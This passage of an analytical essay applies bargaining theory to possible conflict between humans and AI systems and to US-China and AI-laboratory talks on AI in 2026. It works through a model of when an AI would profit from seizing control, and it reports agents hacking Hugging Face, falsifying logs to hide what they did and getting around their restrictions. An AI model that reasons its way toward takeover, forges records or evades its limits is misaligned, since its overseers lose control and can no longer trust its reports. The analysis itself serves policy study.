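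With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its enemy will too. Shared boundaries help each side expect restraint from the other. But AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans could not offer to spare theirs in return. Data centres may also be inside human cities, which would make it hard to attack one without harming the other.

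This part of the argument may underrate explicit agreements. Shared boundaries matter most when enemies can't talk or can't trust what they hear. If AI systems could make binding commitments, the two sides could write down the limits of a war and check that both kept to them. Goldstein mentions an old proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists", which could match each human city with a particular group of computers. The humans would still need to verify that the AI systems valued those computers and had no copies elsewhere.

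The shift in power is also easier to prevent than it is between states. A declining state usually can't stop its rival from growing, but humans supply the chips, electricity and training that AI systems need to improve. Goldstein therefore recommends a cap on AI capabilities. A single human power could impose one, but several competing powers would need a treaty, because any that stopped alone might fall behind. Competition between human powers could thus make war with AI systems more likely.

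Divisions among humans could also give AI systems allies. In the AI Futures Project's sequel, Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. But AI systems may be divided as well. *AI 2027 Response* suggests that an advanced system might hold back from building a successor because it fears the successor won't share its values. Such a system is a declining power. It might accept a small but secure share from humans before its replacement arrives, or take a desperate risk.

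Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI system would gain by seizing control. In the model, a system earns 1 unit per period until humans shut it down. If it discounts the future by 1 per cent and faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, staying under human control is worth about 50 units. A takeover is worth 99 units minus its cost, so the system seizes control if the cost is below about 49. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if a system loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because either the system will attempt one or humans will shut it down first.

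That conclusion assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the parties can't make a deal. If a failed attempt would leave the system with nothing, a takeover would be worth trying only if its chance of success were above about 51 per cent, even if success involved no losses. If humans could also credibly promise to cut the shutdown risk to 0.1 per cent per period, not attempting a takeover would be worth about 91 units to the system, and the chance of success it would need would rise to about 92 per cent. A system that wasn't certain of winning might well prefer that promise to a fight.

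Humans would have to decide whether making a promise to an AI system was worth the risk. A promise they could easily break would not reassure the system, but a binding one would require them to give up most of their power to switch it off. If the system then grew stronger and demanded more, they would have less to bargain with.

Goldstein's other proposals carry a similar risk. He suggests giving AI systems property rights so that they gain from trade, including them in democratic institutions, and perhaps granting them a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its border. Each proposal would give AI systems more to lose from a war, but also more power. Trade may be the easiest to start with, because humans could extend it gradually and withdraw it if the AI systems broke the agreement.

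## The United States, China and the laboratories in 2026

Humans still did the bargaining over AI in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and their governments began a new series of talks on AI. The leading American AI companies, often called laboratories, argued over whether to slow down.

### How many powers there are

In September 2026 American companies had the best AI models, and Chinese companies had the best models that anyone could download. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at the end of the month. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, two other Chinese models.

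The gap between the two countries was therefore about 12 points, but three weeks earlier the leading American models had scored only 53, less than 7 points above Xiaomi's. Test scores don't translate directly into months of lead or into military power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Their estimate is easier to interpret, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

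Several developers are clearly powers. Anthropic and OpenAI scored a few points apart in September, Google announced a new frontier model at the end of that month, and Meta and xAI were also training large models. Open Chinese models give many other companies and governments access to AI somewhat below the frontier.

The American advantage in chips looks larger. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in November that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China's chip industry was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But China also has leverage as the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon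 Curtain’*.

The United States and China are the two leading AI states, and the United States is ahead. Trump gave the same ranking after the Shenzhen summit, with no other country in contention. But his government does not run the American laboratories, so the two countries cannot yet be treated as two single actors. An agreement between the presidents would work only if each could make his country's companies comply.

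Each country also has a group of partners. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, has 26 signatories. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, has 37 members. The Standard compares the two groups to the Cold War alliances but points out that Pax Silica is non-binding and that Kazakhstan belongs to both. Australia and Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and within days agreed to work with China on AI. In Wayman's terms, two states hold most of the power, but they have not divided other states into two hostile camps.

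Twenty states and the European Union have signed a declaration on AI, but the United States and China, where the most powerful systems are built, did not join. Middle powers probably have more influence through what they supply than through declarations. Japan makes equipment and materials for chip factories, South Korea dominates advanced memory chips, and Australia provides critical minerals. If such countries acted together, they could make their exports conditional on safety rules, but each would lose sales and risk retaliation from a much larger trading partner.

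### Whether China is racing

According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. It is less clear that Chinese leaders see a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubted it, and the events of the autumn don't settle this.

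Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the competition within a year or two would have good reason to buy every chip it could get. Buying few makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and doesn't want to depend on a supplier that could cut it off. But Chinese leaders might want superintelligence badly and think it is further away than Americans do.

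Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. This is weak evidence too, because a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the country ahead, whether or not it cares about safety. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. That goal is a reason to adopt AI quickly, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

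*The Manhattan Trap* describes a trust dilemma in which each state would hold back from racing to superintelligence if it expected the other to do the same. The uncertainty therefore matters, because if American leaders mistake ordinary industrial competition for such a race, they may start one themselves.

### The September summit

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same day, Trump said he did not expect the summit to produce any guardrails. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, Political Wire reported in *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi nonetheless urged safeguards during his White House visit, according to The Business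 Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue with another exchange by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. None of these measures limited what either country could build. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue".

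The published terms did not define an incident or specify what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested several answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident involving nuclear command systems.

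### What a hotline can prove

The incident channel is meant to solve a problem of private information. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese power station, Chinese leaders would need to know whether the United States had ordered the attack. An agent could plausibly do this by accident. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

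A phone call alone is weak evidence that an attack was an accident, because a government that had launched it on purpose would say the same. The caller has to provide evidence that an attacker would find hard to fake. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. After a real accident, the other government can produce convincing computer logs 80 per cent of the time, while a deliberate attacker can forge them 10 per cent of the time. Receiving convincing logs then lowers the chance that the attack was deliberate to about 5 per cent. If an attacker can forge them 60 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 24 per cent.

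AI could make such forgeries easier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A government deceived by its own company's AI could therefore pass on false records in good faith. The channel would work better if each country kept records that its AI systems could not alter and the two sides agreed in advance how to check them.

The companies also have to tell their governments what happened. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for informing each other. He added that the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged. A detailed report might reveal how an AI system works or which networks are easy to enter. A government might therefore stay silent after an incident even if it had no bad intentions to hide.

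### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to set up the alert channel and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

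Six days later the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips again, this time including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on the risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump had ruled out guardrails in September, but now said that he and Xi would create some together. He told an interviewer that they "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum guardrails, BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no announced date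 for negotiating them and no explanation of how they would apply.

Bessent then described a more specific understanding that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, but this understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

| Issue | What the two sides accepted | What was missing or refused | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A direct channel | A definition of an incident and a way to check reports | Private information |
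| Testing of models | An exchange of methods, as Bessent expected | Access to each other's systems or results | Private information, since tests can reveal weaknesses |
| Military decisions | Human involvement, by Bessent's account | A written text, definitions and monitoring | Commitment |
| Advanced chips | Licensed sales of the H200 | Better chips and freer remote access | Commitment, since chips make the buyer stronger |
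| Pace of AI development | Unspecified joint guardrails | Any limit on training or release | Commitment, and each side's hope of winning |

### Humans in command

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The military understanding Bessent described would go further, covering major military operations in general. But in its summary, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to approve each strike.

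Neither side could easily check the other's compliance. A weapon that waits for human approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to remove the requirement with a software change. A government that expected its enemy to remove it during a war would be tempted to do so first, because a force that waits for approval reacts more slowly.

The promise may still have some value in peacetime, since both governments have their own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war. It is weakest during a fast-moving conflict, when a commander may feel there is no time to question a machine's advice. Liao said commanders could come to rely on machines in this way if there are no clear limits on which decisions humans must make.

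### Chips as a concession

After the summit, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell none. He admitted that China would then make its own. Refusing to sell therefore slows China down now but reduces American leverage later, because the United States can't threaten to withhold chips that China no longer needs.

China could not reliably promise the United States how it would use the extra strength it gained from buying chips. Fearon's remedy for this problem, small and gradual concessions, seems to favour renting chips over selling them. If China broke an agreement, an American company could cut off rented chips in a day, but it could not take back chips it had already delivered.

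The Commerce Department chose instead to restrict this kind of access. One argument for the restriction is that a customer who loses access to the chips can keep the model trained on them. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who is really renting a data centre. If inspectors could confirm who the users are and keep trained models inside the data centre, rented access would be a much more useful concession.

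Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. A strict ban would rule out Patell and Guest's idea of keeping American chips in another country as a guarantee of good behaviour, as well as MacAskill's plan to put half of a joint project's data centres outside the United States.

### Why neither side offered to slow down

At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed any rules that would control or stifle superintelligence. According to the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough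 to believe it could catch up.

If both are right, the two countries may be too optimistic to make a deal, as in 1946. Suppose control of AI is worth 1, the United States puts its chance of winning a race at 0.8, China puts its own at 0.4, and each expects racing to do it 0.05 worth of harm. The United States will then demand at least 0.75 and China at least 0.35. Those demands total 1.10, which is more than there is to divide, so no deal is possible.

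Now suppose both come to fear accidents more, so that each expects losses of 0.15 from racing. The United States will settle for 0.65 and China for 0.25, which leaves 0.10 to share. A better understanding of the danger can therefore make a deal possible even if neither side becomes less confident of winning. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The example gives some reason to value that modest goal.

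Even then, the two sides would have to agree on where to stop. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and China might demand something in return. The same issue arises with nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but Global Times reported the argument that three-way negotiations would be unfair because China's arsenal is much smaller. The United States might fear that China would use a freeze to catch up in secret. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

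### Promises among the laboratories

The American government could enforce an agreement among the laboratories, but so far it has not. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Any coordinated slowdown therefore depends on what the companies believe about one another.

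In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A defender could argue that if a careful company paused while its rivals continued, it would only let a less careful one take the lead. Rivals would also have had little reason to believe a promise that Anthropic had such strong reasons to break.

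But the condition isn't met when a pause is most needed, because no company is significantly ahead of all the others in a close race. If every laboratory adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, and none would in the kind of close race that Armstrong and colleagues found so dangerous.

Several companies paused work later in the year without asking their rivals to do the same. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models when another agent got around its restrictions. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

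These pauses show that a laboratory will sometimes stop even when its rivals don't. However, OpenAI and Anthropic acted after their own systems had broken into other organisations, and OpenAI could have lost customers or faced lawsuits if it had released an unreliable model. The pauses were also short. If the American lead is about six months, a two-week pause uses up about 8 per cent of it. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would accept a much longer delay to reduce a danger that fell mainly on others.

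On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

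Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's delay of Muse. He may be right that companies can handle some dangers individually, but delaying one unsafe model does not commit a company to hold back if its rivals go ahead. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, one of the inventors of MAIM, published an essay warning against handing society over to AI. He called on researchers to depart from the "default path", VOA reported, but his appeal was not company policy.

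One reluctant company can prevent an agreement. Suppose five laboratories are each willing to slow down only if the other four do, and each thinks that any one rival has an 80 per cent chance of complying. If those chances are independent, all four will comply with a probability of 41 per cent. A company that is far behind matters less, because the others could slow down for a while without being overtaken. A law could set a common rule so that companies didn't have to guess whether their rivals would comply, but Trump opposes rules that would restrain the companies, and Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. A slowdown among American companies would therefore be easier to sustain if the two governments had an agreement that also covered Chinese ones.

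### What outsiders could check

The pledges and pauses also differ in how much of them an outsider can see:

| Action | Depends on rivals? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy on pausing | Yes, on its lead over them | The published policy, but not how Anthropic judges its lead |
| Pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Very little beyond the companies' own accounts |
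| Delayed or cancelled releases at OpenAI and Meta | No | Whether the model is on sale, but not whether the company uses it internally |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic committed first and OpenAI matched it | Whether evaluators are present, and whatever they are free to publish |
| Coordination on the pace of progress | Yes | Nothing until the companies agree on a limit |

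A company could cancel a release and still use the model to speed up its own research. Its rivals would see a delay in sales while it continued to extend its lead. To confirm a real pause, evaluators would need to see how the company was using all its large computing sites, including rented ones. They would also need the right to report a violation without the company's permission.

If evaluators' reports show a developer that its rival is close, the developer may cut its precautions. Evaluators could reduce this danger by confirming only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit, not how capable its newest system was. The same arrangement might suit the American and Chinese governments, which also need to check each other's promises without giving away their own methods.
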